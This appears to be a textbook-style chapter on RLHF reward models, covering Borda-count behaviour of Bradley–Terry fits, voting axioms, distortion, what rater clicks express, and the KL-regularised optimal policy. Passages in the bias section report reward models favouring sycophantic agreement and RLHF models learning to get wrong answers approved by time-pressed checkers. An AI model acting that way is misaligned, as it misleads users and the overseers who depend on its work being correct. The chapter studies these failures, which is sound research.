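Suppose raters compare three answers, X, Y and Z. Sixty per cent rank them X, Y, Z, and 40 per cent rank them Y, Z, X. Every pair comes up equally often, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average win rate | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
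| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

A majority prefers X to Y, and a majority prefers X to Z, yet Y gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that Y is preferred to X 58 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 40 per cent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. When raters compare all pairs equally often and the reward model is free to give each answer any score, the scores rank answers by their average win rate. That is the Borda count, a voting method that usually awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. The reason is fairly simple:

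1. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score is the number of wins the model predicts for it minus the number it actually had.
2. At the lowest loss every slope is zero, so each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins.
3. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins.
4. The answer with the most actual wins must therefore have the highest score.

This isn't obviously a bad way to choose. Forty per cent of raters put X last, whereas everyone puts Y first or second, and many committees would happily settle on Y. But developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model have adopted a voting rule, probably without meaning to, and the rule has some known quirks.

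The result depends on which comparisons the developers collect. Y leads because it beats Z every time, so X would come top if nobody compared Y with Z. The Borda count also rewards tactical voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60 per cent who favour X pretended to rank Z above Y, Y's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and X would win with 0.6.

A more serious problem is that comparisons record which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, most of whom have well-off parents. Raters mostly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose reading about the grant makes 80 per cent of students worse off by 1 point and 20 per cent better off by 20 points. Mentioning it then benefits students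 by 3.2 points on average, but answers that mention it lose 80 per cent of comparisons and get the lower score.

More data wouldn't help, because the comparisons would be the same if the 20 per cent gained only 2 points each, and including the grant would then lower the average by 0.4 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the ranking by average value. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the ranking does match average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The scores are therefore more trustworthy when raters differ only by accident than when some answers matter far more to some people.

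### Tests from voting theory

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, judge voting rules by the axioms they satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires the scores to rank one answer above another if every rater does. Pairwise majority consistency requires that when a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the scores produce that ranking if the reward model can produce it.

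The example above violates majority consistency, because the majority ranking is X, Y, Z and the scores give Y, X, Z. A reward model that can give each answer any score satisfies Pareto optimality. But actual reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so they work from features of the answers. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and proved that the Bradley–Terry fit can then fail both axioms.

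A version of their construction shows how a reward model can ignore a preference that every rater shares. Suppose three answers are scored on detail and warmth, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty per cent of raters rank them in that order, because they like detail and like warmth even more. The other 40 per cent also like warmth, but they dislike detail more strongly, so they rank the answers in reverse. The best-fitting reward model gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of zero.

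Suppose we add a slightly altered copy of each answer. The copy of the third answer is slightly warmer and less detailed than the original. Everyone prefers this copy, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. But the fitted weights, which are a compromise between the two groups, still reward detail and ignore warmth, so the reward model scores the copy below the original.

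Ge and colleagues prove this for a broad class of losses, so replacing the logistic function with a similar one won't help. They also stress that the result is theoretical. A real reward model learns its features along with its weights, so it might learn a feature that captures the raters' agreement. The proof shows that the standard method doesn't guarantee a reward model will follow unanimous raters, but it doesn't show that deployed models often overrule them.

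### How much average value can be lost

Axioms concern the ranking, not how much value users lose. Gölz and colleagues measure that loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the policy a method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 4 means that users could get only a quarter of the average value that was possible.

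They assume that each user values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(β × [u(y₁) − u(y₂)])

The number β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99 per cent of the time. Some noise is useful because how often users pick the worse answer reveals how strongly they prefer the better one, which perfectly consistent choices would hide.

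Comparisons give strong preferences less weight than they should, because the probability of choosing an answer can't exceed 1, however strongly someone prefers it. Suppose β = 5 and 20 per cent of users value answer *a* at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 80 per cent value *a* at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority nearly always pick *a*. The majority, who only slightly prefer the others, pick *a* 38 per cent of the time. When the comparisons are pooled, *a* and every other answer each win almost exactly half the time. The data therefore don't distinguish *a* from the rest, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

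Gölz and colleagues show that if each user supplies one comparison, no method at all can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β = 5. RLHF without a KL penalty, which amounts to picking the Borda winner, has a distortion of at most the square of this number, or about 6.4. With a limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β. The scores fit the pairs that raters compared most often, and the limit may force the policy to choose between answers they rarely compared. If developers choose which answers to pair in certain correlated ways, there is no bound at all.

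These are worst cases from contrived examples, not estimates for a particular chatbot. But the same arithmetic applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that it shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking can depend heavily on which models are compared with each other.

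### Repairs and their costs

One response is to change the voting rule. A rule based only on which answer the majority prefers in each pair can satisfy majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that any such rule fails Pareto optimality when scores are weighted sums of features. They propose a rule that must respect unanimous preferences and otherwise ranks answers by how many others they beat, as far as the features allow. It satisfies both criteria and runs reasonably fast.

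The rule requires knowing or estimating the majority's choice on every pair and whether it was unanimous, which is difficult when most comparisons go to a single rater. It also fails separability, which requires, roughly, that two groups with the same result keep it when they merge. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm that accepts partial data and cyclical majorities. This algorithm violates the two main axioms less often than the standard fit does, but it is also designed for weighted sums, and how to extend it to other reward models is an open question. For the smaller problem of near-duplicates, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes work that restores robustness by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss.

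Another option, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion exactly matches the lower bound above, regardless of how the developers sample the comparisons or how tightly they restrict the policy. In the election between X, Y and Z, Nash learning would pick X.

That isn't always the better result. Suppose the 60 per cent value X at 1, Y at 0.9 and Z at 0, while the 40 per cent value Y at 1, Z at 0.9 and X at 0. The average value is 0.60 for X and 0.94 for Y, so the ordinary reward model makes the better choice by favouring Y. Nash learning protects against the worst case but can do worse in milder cases like this one. A group can also do badly even when the average is good, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees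 for groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the reward model but have it give each answer a range of possible scores. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model that information. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explain. The result was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but it fell to 0.53 on the combined data, which indicated that relevant information was missing.

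They then used the ranges to make the reward model cautious, by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of jailbreaks. The best cautious version did so for 13 per cent, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Versions that used ranges without the caution did slightly worse than the ordinary model, preferring the harmful answer for 30 to 32 per cent of jailbreaks.

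Scoring an answer near the bottom of its range is a sensible precaution when raters disagree about harm. But it lowers the score of any answer that divides raters, whatever the reason. Information about the Pell Grant divides them too, so scoring it this way would give even more weight to the preferences of students who don't need it.

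## What a rater's choice expresses: preference, judgement or rule

Comparisons record which answer a rater clicked as "better" but not why, and we need to know why before we can say that a reward model has learned what raters prefer. Suppose a rater sees the curt, correct answer about knuckles (B) beside the fuller, friendlier one (C) and clicks on C. There are at least five possible reasons for that choice.

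| What the click records | Why the rater chose C | What might have changed the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A wish for oneself | They would rather receive C. | A different mood |
| A judgement that the answer is good of its kind | They like short answers, but think C is better health advice. | Finding out that C is inaccurate |
| Obedience to the guidelines | They think C is padded, but the guidelines favour complete answers. | New guidelines |
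| A guess at what the user wants | They suppose that anyone who asks this is worried. | Learning that the user was writing a quiz |
| An impression formed in little time | C mentions studies and looks thorough. | Another five minutes |

Haste can combine with any of the other four, since a hurried rater may misjudge an answer, misapply a rule or misread the user. But all five produce the same record, so training raises C's score relative to B's in every case.

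A rater's judgement about what the user wanted can be mistaken, but no fact about the user can make a rater mistaken in simply liking response C better. For example, if the user wanted one line for a quiz, the guess that they wanted reassurance is wrong, even if a hundred raters made it.

Preferences and judgements also need to be combined across raters in different ways. It seems fair to give everyone's preferences equal weight, but some people's judgements are better informed than others'. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers who collect judgements about harm might choose the raters it would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. They also imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, that is good evidence that they would enjoy it, but it does little to show that a chatbot should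 produce them.

Some researchers ask raters which answer they would prefer to receive, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten of its participants repeated the task three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. We would expect that rate if each person had a favourite in each pair and picked it 80 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better.

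People who chose according to their own wishes thus agreed with themselves slightly less often than InstructGPT's raters, who shared guidelines, agreed with one another (73 per cent). I wouldn't rely on this comparison, because the tasks were different and ten people is a tiny sample. But we would expect this result if much of the agreement between raters came from their instructions.

### How much the guidelines decide

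For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. A less truthful or harmless answer could win only if it was much more helpful, only slightly worse in those respects, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. Raters also had to consider what a user meant to ask, even if the question was badly worded. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that they think about which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so a choice could express the rater's own preference as well as a rule, a judgement or a guess about what the user meant.

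The training guidelines, which put helpfulness first, could reverse a choice. Suppose a parent asks for a note telling their son that cracking his knuckles will give him arthritis. One answer supplies the note, and the other explains that this is a myth and offers a different note. Raters would probably choose the first answer under the training guidelines and the second under the evaluation guidelines, even though their tastes had not changed.

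Later guidelines leave even less to taste. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters. The raters first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and clarity, and gave it an overall score for helpfulness. They then compared the answers by fixed priorities:

1. Overall helpfulness comes first, and the gap in helpfulness also sets how strongly the rater should prefer one answer.
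2. Correctness and completeness come next. An answer that names the right winner of Euro 2024 but gets the date and city wrong beats one that gets only the winner wrong, because the user asked who won.
3. Clarity comes third.
4. Length and complexity count only when everything else is equal. If the answers still seem tied, the rater should slightly prefer the shorter one.

Under these rules, the choice between B and C depends on C's last sentence, which tells people with a painful joint to have it looked at. A rater who finds this useful should choose C as more complete. One who finds it irrelevant should rate C as less clear, and one who considers the answers tied should choose B because it is shorter. Whether the rater enjoys C's friendly tone should barely affect the choice.

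The question about knuckles might never reach this stage, because NVIDIA told raters to flag and skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and a strict rater could count it as a medical request. A reward model trained on the data would still score answers to such questions, but it would have to generalize from ratings on other subjects.

The researchers also removed disagreement. Each comparison went to three to five raters, and the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another. If those three were still far apart, the researchers dropped the comparison because they judged that it was too subjective or that raters had missed something. The remaining ratings had an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Wang and colleagues credit this partly to the filtering, so we can infer little from the score about how often people would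 agree without filtering.

How strongly raters say they prefer an answer may depend partly on how they were trained. Raters managed by Scale AI mostly chose "better", while those managed by another company, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". The companies may have taught their raters different habits, although Translated's raters also worked on different prompts, which may have been easier.

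Other projects openly combine these readings of a rater's choice. In *Cheems* (2025), which covers Chinese reward models, raters score answers by set criteria and then break ties by "overall user preference", without any criteria. The resulting ranking doesn't show which places came from the criteria and which from the tie-breaks. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators write a rubric, then a program or an AI scores the answers, and a person checks the result. The researchers keep a comparison only if that person agrees with it, so the checker can only reject preferences, not add them.

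### The argument against preferences as the target

If raters mostly apply standards, it seems odd to say that RLHF aligns a chatbot with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build this into a broader argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A preference is only an ordering of options. The word can mean that someone tends to choose one option, likes it more or judges it better overall, but in no case does the ordering include a reason.
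2. People construct their preferences from reasons, and those reasons involve values such as honesty, beauty and health. Someone evaluates the options by each value, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides.
3. Different reasons can produce the same ordering, so the ordering alone doesn't settle what the person would want in a new situation.
4. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect or adapt to what is available, and they depend on other people's preferences and norms. When a person's orderings conflict, we need some further standard to choose between them.
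5. Preferences are therefore not basic in either psychology or ethics, and it is unclear why they should be the target of alignment.
6. Raters in RLHF mostly judge how good an answer is of its kind, for example how helpful or harmless it is. Developers are already training models to meet the norms of a role, whatever they call it.
7. An assistant should answer to the norms of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms.

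The third premise matters in practice. Suppose two raters choose C over B, one because it is cheerful and the other because it mentions when to see a doctor. If a user then asks about chest pain, the first reason favours cheerful reassurance, while the second favours a list of warning signs. A reward model that had learned to favour cheerfulness could do real harm, even if it had correctly predicted every choice about knuckles.

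A good assistant, on this view, would also recognise that some choices are hard. If a user can't decide whether to emigrate, the assistant would help them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would respect the values behind a request and sometimes refuse to help one person harm another.

The step from the fifth premise to the conclusion is less secure, because a preference can derive from other reasons and still be the right thing to act on. A doctor can treat a patient's wish to refuse an operation as decisive, even though the wish may derive from many reasons. The sixth premise is a claim about particular datasets, and it fits NVIDIA's dataset much better than one in which participants picked the answer they would like to receive. If people have to agree on an assistant's norms, someone will also have to ask them which norms they prefer.

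Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a reward model's single score can work in a narrow setting, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. They object to extending scores learned in one setting to an assistant that helps with everything.

### Why preferences might still be the best measure

Preferences can be defended on practical grounds, without claiming that they are the foundation of ethics. People usually know their own circumstances better than a developer does. Comparing two answers is quick and requires no agreement about what makes an answer good, so two users who like C for different reasons can both have it. Researchers can also test a model's predictions against new choices, which is much easier than testing whether the model has understood someone's idea of a good life.

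The defence also has a moral side. If a developer overrides people's choices because they seem to come from the wrong values, the developer has to decide what is good for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar argument about instructions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, tells them to follow a chain of command. OpenAI doesn't want its own view of what benefits society to determine which instructions the models obey, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

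This is a strong argument for letting users choose for themselves. It is much weaker when hired raters choose for strangers, because the raters and the people who wrote their guidelines are deciding what users will get. That arrangement is already paternalistic, and replacing the raters' preferences with explicit norms might make the paternalism easier to see.

Some choices also seem to be poor guides to what a person wants, even for themselves. Economists and philosophers have proposed leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction, correcting preferences for bias, or consulting people's preferences about their own preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Full-Stack Alignment* that each proposal adds a value judgement from outside the preferences themselves, because someone has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice.

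They add that even choosing the questions requires a theory of value. To find out whether someone values integrity, we might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure, but we would only think of those questions if we already knew something about integrity. This shows that preferences can't be a wholly neutral measure, though a defender can reply that a modest theory, used to pick questions and set aside obvious distortions, still leaves most of the decisions to the person concerned.

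### Richer accounts of value

Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which represent what a value is for and how it relates to other values. Someone who puts work before friends may be ambitious or under pressure from family, and their preference ordering would be the same either way. A thick model should separate lasting values from addictions and passing fashions, represent norms that people share, and apply the reasons for a value to new situations. If a user asks about health, for example, an assistant might work out that they care more about vitality and joy than living as long as possible.

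This would help with the chest-pain example, where the comparison left out the reason for choosing C. But Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working implementations. A thick model can also be wrong about why someone chose an answer, and a user may find it harder to correct a theory about their values than a prediction about their clicks.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how 94 papers use the word "values". They noted whether each paper defined values, treated them as measurable, and allowed for more than one basic kind. Most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in.

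The sample probably exaggerates this somewhat. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, all closely tied to learning from human feedback, and collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Papers found this way will tend to use preferences. Still, these were highly cited papers on value alignment, and one might have expected more of them to define what they were aligning models with.

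### Length, agreement and familiar wording

Reward models also pick up features of answers that have little to do with quality. In each case, the model may mispredict what raters prefer, or correctly predict a preference they wouldn't endorse. One test is to point the feature out to raters and let them choose again. If they change their minds, their first choice was a poor record of what they wanted. If they don't, the reward model was accurate, and developers have to decide whether to act on the preference.

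Singhal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF gave over supervised fine-tuning. RM-Bench measures reward models' bias towards length and formatting more directly. In its hard comparisons, the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the correct one. Wang and colleagues report that the previous best reward model chose correctly in 56.1 per cent of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Over the whole test, that model scored 70.1 per cent and their own best model scored 82.4 per cent, so reward models can improve a good deal.

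A preference for longer answers isn't always a mistake. C is longer than B because it has more information, and many people would still choose C after a second look. But nobody who understood the hard RM-Bench comparisons would stand by a wrong answer because it had more bullet points. Choosing the longer answer can therefore reflect a real preference in one comparison and an error in another, and a reward model that adds a fixed bonus for length will treat both cases the same way.

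**Agreement with the user.** Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that an answer's agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose in comparisons collected by Anthropic. They also tested an Anthropic reward model on common misconceptions. In 95 per cent of cases, it scored an answer that endorsed the user's mistake above one that merely corrected it. It did this much less often when the correction came with an explanation, which suggests that C would have a better chance than B of being preferred if the user firmly believed the myth.

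Raters for a later dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), wrote down their reasons, and a language model sorted these into categories. About 90 per cent of the explanations mentioned factors close to those in the guidelines, 5.9 per cent mentioned style, and only 1.4 per cent mentioned factors classed as sycophantic. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidance worked. It may have, but the figures describe stated reasons, which may not be what caused the choices. People rarely write that they chose an answer because it was flattering, especially when they know that someone will check their explanation against the guidelines.

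Hired raters are also judging answers that flatter someone else. A rater who picks the agreeable answer may share the user's opinion, or may guess that the user wants agreement. Users' own ratings are better evidence of whether people prefer answers that flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

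Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people discuss real conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A reward model that learned to favour those answers would accurately model these people's preferences, but I suspect that many of them wouldn't endorse those preferences after learning how the conversations had affected them.

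**Typical wording.** People tend to like what is familiar. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked at pairs of answers that were equally correct and found that raters tended to favour the one that a base model considered more probable. They describe the score as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α ln p(y | x)

where q is the answer's quality, p is its probability under the base model, and a positive α means that typical wording earns a bonus. Suppose B and C are equally good and α is 0.5. B is three times as common as C in the invented web text, so it gains 0.5 × ln 3, or about 0.55. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would then choose B 63 per cent of the time.

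This bonus means that raters' choices partly favour wording that was common in the pretraining data. That may be harmless for a health question, because familiar wording is easier to follow. It is harder to defend for poems or jokes, where few people would say they want the more ordinary of two equally good ones. They may still choose it, and a reward model that correctly predicts those choices will then contradict their stated taste.

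### Approval without correctness

Training on approval may make a model more convincing without making it more often right. This would be more worrying than changes in length or typicality, which might only affect an answer's style. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, people approved the model's work more often, but it wasn't correct more often. The rate at which they approved wrong work rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

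Here the two explanations are fairly easy to choose between. The participants were trying to approve correct work, so they would have withdrawn their approval if someone had shown them the mistakes. The training signal reflected what convinced them in a few minutes, which is a poor measure of what they wanted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that raters work under time pressure and may reward a confident answer even if it is wrong.

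RLHF doesn't always have this effect, since most InstructGPT models beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. A rater who already knows that the knuckle story is a myth can reject answer A in seconds. Raters are more likely to prefer a wrong answer when checking it takes longer than the time they have, and as models do harder work, more of their answers will take that long to check.

### Written principles and AI judges

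Developers can also replace the rater with an AI. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic showed a language model two answers and a written principle, asked which answer was less harmful, and trained a reward model on its judgements. People still compared answers for helpfulness. The AI's judgement was a probability rather than a single choice, so it could favour an answer by 80 to 20. This probability measures the AI's confidence in its choice, not how much better the answer is.

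An AI judge's choice is meant to apply a stated principle, not to express what the judge wants for itself. But a principle such as "choose the more helpful answer" doesn't define helpfulness, so the judge relies on an understanding of the word that comes from pretraining and usually from earlier human comparisons as well. Human tastes therefore still affect the result, along with the judge's own. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which researchers had used to label two popular datasets, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. It also made the correct choice on only 86 per cent of one standard test.

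Guidelines are easier to study when the judge is an AI. *AIR* (2025) varied the judge's instructions from none at all to detailed questions written for each prompt. This would be difficult with human raters, who can't forget the guidelines they have read. But Smart and colleagues worry that replacing people with AI judges makes it harder for anyone to contest a model's values. A human rater can at least object to an instruction or complain that a question makes no sense.

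The principles have become long public documents. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and asks for good judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. It asks Claude to help people on their own terms but avoid flattery, and to encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It also suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position. Anthropic has Claude use the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

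This is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. The standard is explicitly based on a role, and a user's immediate preference is evidence of what would help them but does not settle the question. What a person would endorse on reflection is still a kind of preference, but no one has recorded it by choosing a response, so the model has to infer it.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on authority. OpenAI explains that nobody can override its hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm and illegality, but that developers and users can change the defaults that govern other behaviour. The way a user writes can be enough to change a default about tone, but defaults about truthfulness change only on explicit instruction. The model can therefore switch from C to B without being told if a user plainly enjoys short, dry replies, but it shouldn't switch to A because the user plainly enjoys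 the myth. Under the Model Spec, then, only some of a user's preferences affect the answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarifies how models should treat false premises, which would cover someone who asks how soon the arthritis will start.

OpenAI says its Model Spec partly describes how its models behave and partly sets a target for them, usually zero to three months ahead of the current models. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI may change either the behaviour or the text. A hired rater who disagrees with the guidelines cannot change them, although anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and the company says public feedback has led to many.

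Edelman and colleagues criticise both approaches for leaving values as plain text, whose meaning depends on how a model interprets it. Their example is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming a slur. Anthropic's constitution partly addresses the criticism by giving reasons, which a model can apply to cases that the text doesn't mention. The Model Spec's levels of authority also provide some structure, but they do more to settle whose instruction takes priority than to explain why a value matters. OpenAI defends detailed text by arguing that intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make, and that people can't debate a rule such as "be helpful and safe" until someone spells it out.

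### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, for example by comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. Developers call a reward based on such a check a verifiable reward. It doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer, so length, flattery and familiar wording don't increase it unless they help the answer pass.

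When the reward comes from checking answers against a known solution or a set of tests, it depends on what the check measures. If the known solution is wrong, training will favour answers that repeat the error, and if the tests miss a fault, it will favour answers that contain it. People also choose which tasks to check and what counts as passing, much as they write guidelines for raters.

Suppose a check gives each knuckle answer one point if it denies the link with arthritis and zero if it asserts it. A scores 0, while B and C both score 1. The check settles the dispute about the myth without relying on anyone's opinion, but it can't determine whether a worried person should get the curt answer or the friendly one. Wang and colleagues similarly note that no program can easily verify a story's pace or creativity, and that leading AI companies were still hiring human specialists to label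 data in 2025.

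## Optimising against the reward: what the final policy represents

Whether the scores come from raters, an AI judge or an automatic check, developers generally train the policy to write answers that score highly without drifting too far from the SFT model. This optimisation problem has an exact solution, so we can work out which answers a perfectly trained policy would give and compare them with the answers people write and the ones they choose.

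### The objective and its solution

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the SFT model gives answer y to some prompt, π(y) the policy's probability, and r(y) the answer's score. Training tries to raise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the policy's average score. The second is the KL divergence of the policy from the SFT model, and β is a number that developers choose to set the cost of drifting. (It is unrelated to the β that Gölz and colleagues use for the noise in people's choices.) The best possible policy is

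π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the score:

r(y) = β ln [π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β ln Z

Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π\*(y)]

Training can't change β ln Z. The remaining sum is a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π and π\* are the same, so J is highest when the policy is π\*.

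In the knuckle example, the SFT model gives the myth (A) 10 per cent of the time, the curt correct answer (B) 60 per cent and the fuller one (C) 30 per cent. Their scores are −1, 0 and 1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.1 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.037 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 × e ≈ 0.815 for C. Dividing each by their total, 1.452, gives the fourth row of this table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 60% | 30% | 10% |
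| Demonstrations, and so the SFT model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Raters' choices among all three | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 2.5% | 41% | 56% |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 0.01% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

The third row uses Luce's rule, which makes the chance of choosing an answer proportional to e raised to its score. With β = 1, an answer's share of the policy's output is therefore proportional to its share of the demonstrations times its share of the raters' choices, so the policy matches neither distribution. The myth is uncommon in both, and it is rarer in the policy's output than in either.

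A policy that matched the raters' choices would have J ≈ 0.27, compared with 0.20 for the unchanged SFT model and 0.37 for the best policy. Always answering C would give J = −0.20, because the penalty for drifting from the SFT model outweighs the higher score. If β were above 1.44, the best policy would give B more often than C, even though raters prefer C.

Adding a constant to every score has no effect on the final policy, because Z cancels it, but the size of the gaps between scores does matter. For example, 99 raters in 100 preferred a full stop at the end of C, though hardly anyone cares about it. Training would multiply the odds of the full stop by 99 with β = 1, and by 99⁴, or about 96 million, with β = 0.25.

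### Matching people's choices

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a policy should often match the proportions in which people choose between options. They imagine a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, so a model that only names the favourite leaves out important information.

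With no KL penalty, the best policy gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51 per cent. The penalty prevents this, but it ties the policy to the SFT model. The policy's probabilities match the raters' choices only if β is 1 and the SFT model gives every answer the same probability, which no useful language model does. If the SFT model almost never gives an answer, the trained policy may almost never give it either, even if many raters like it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with related measures of distance doesn't remove the bias.

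They looked for collapse in practice by sampling pairs of answers and comparing the two probabilities within each pair. The starting model usually gave one answer nearly all the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. That makes the result weaker evidence about minority opinions. Any single wording of C may be extremely improbable even though C, in all its wordings, makes up 30 per cent of the SFT model's answers.

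Their solution, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The best policy is then proportional to e^(r(y)) alone, which gives 9/24/67 in the knuckle example. But the KL penalty was also what kept the policy writing sensible text. If a million nonsense strings each scored −5, their combined weight would be about 6,700, against 4.1 for the three real answers, and the policy would write almost nothing but nonsense. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty for answers that are improbable under the starting model and use the entropy bonus for the rest.

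In tests on Llama-2-7B, this lowered the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, and increased the average answer length from 108 tokens to 254. The divergence measures the policy against the reward model rather than against people, so a policy that copied the reward model's mistakes would still score well.

Matching is also a poor aim for questions of fact. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out that we might want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it half of the time. In the knuckle example, a policy that matched the raters' choices would repeat the myth 9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent under the ordinary objective. Matching makes more sense for questions of taste, such as which drink to try.

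### Loss of diversity

Many researchers have found that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, and they have often treated this as a fault in the training process. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it is frequently the correct solution to the problem that developers set. For any two answers, the formula for the best policy gives

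π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

If the scores are equal, the ratio doesn't change, whatever the value of β. Suppose an automatic check gives B and C one point each for denying the link with arthritis. If B starts out twice as common as C, it stays that way. Equal scores therefore preserve the variety among correct answers, without making rare ones more common relative to the others.

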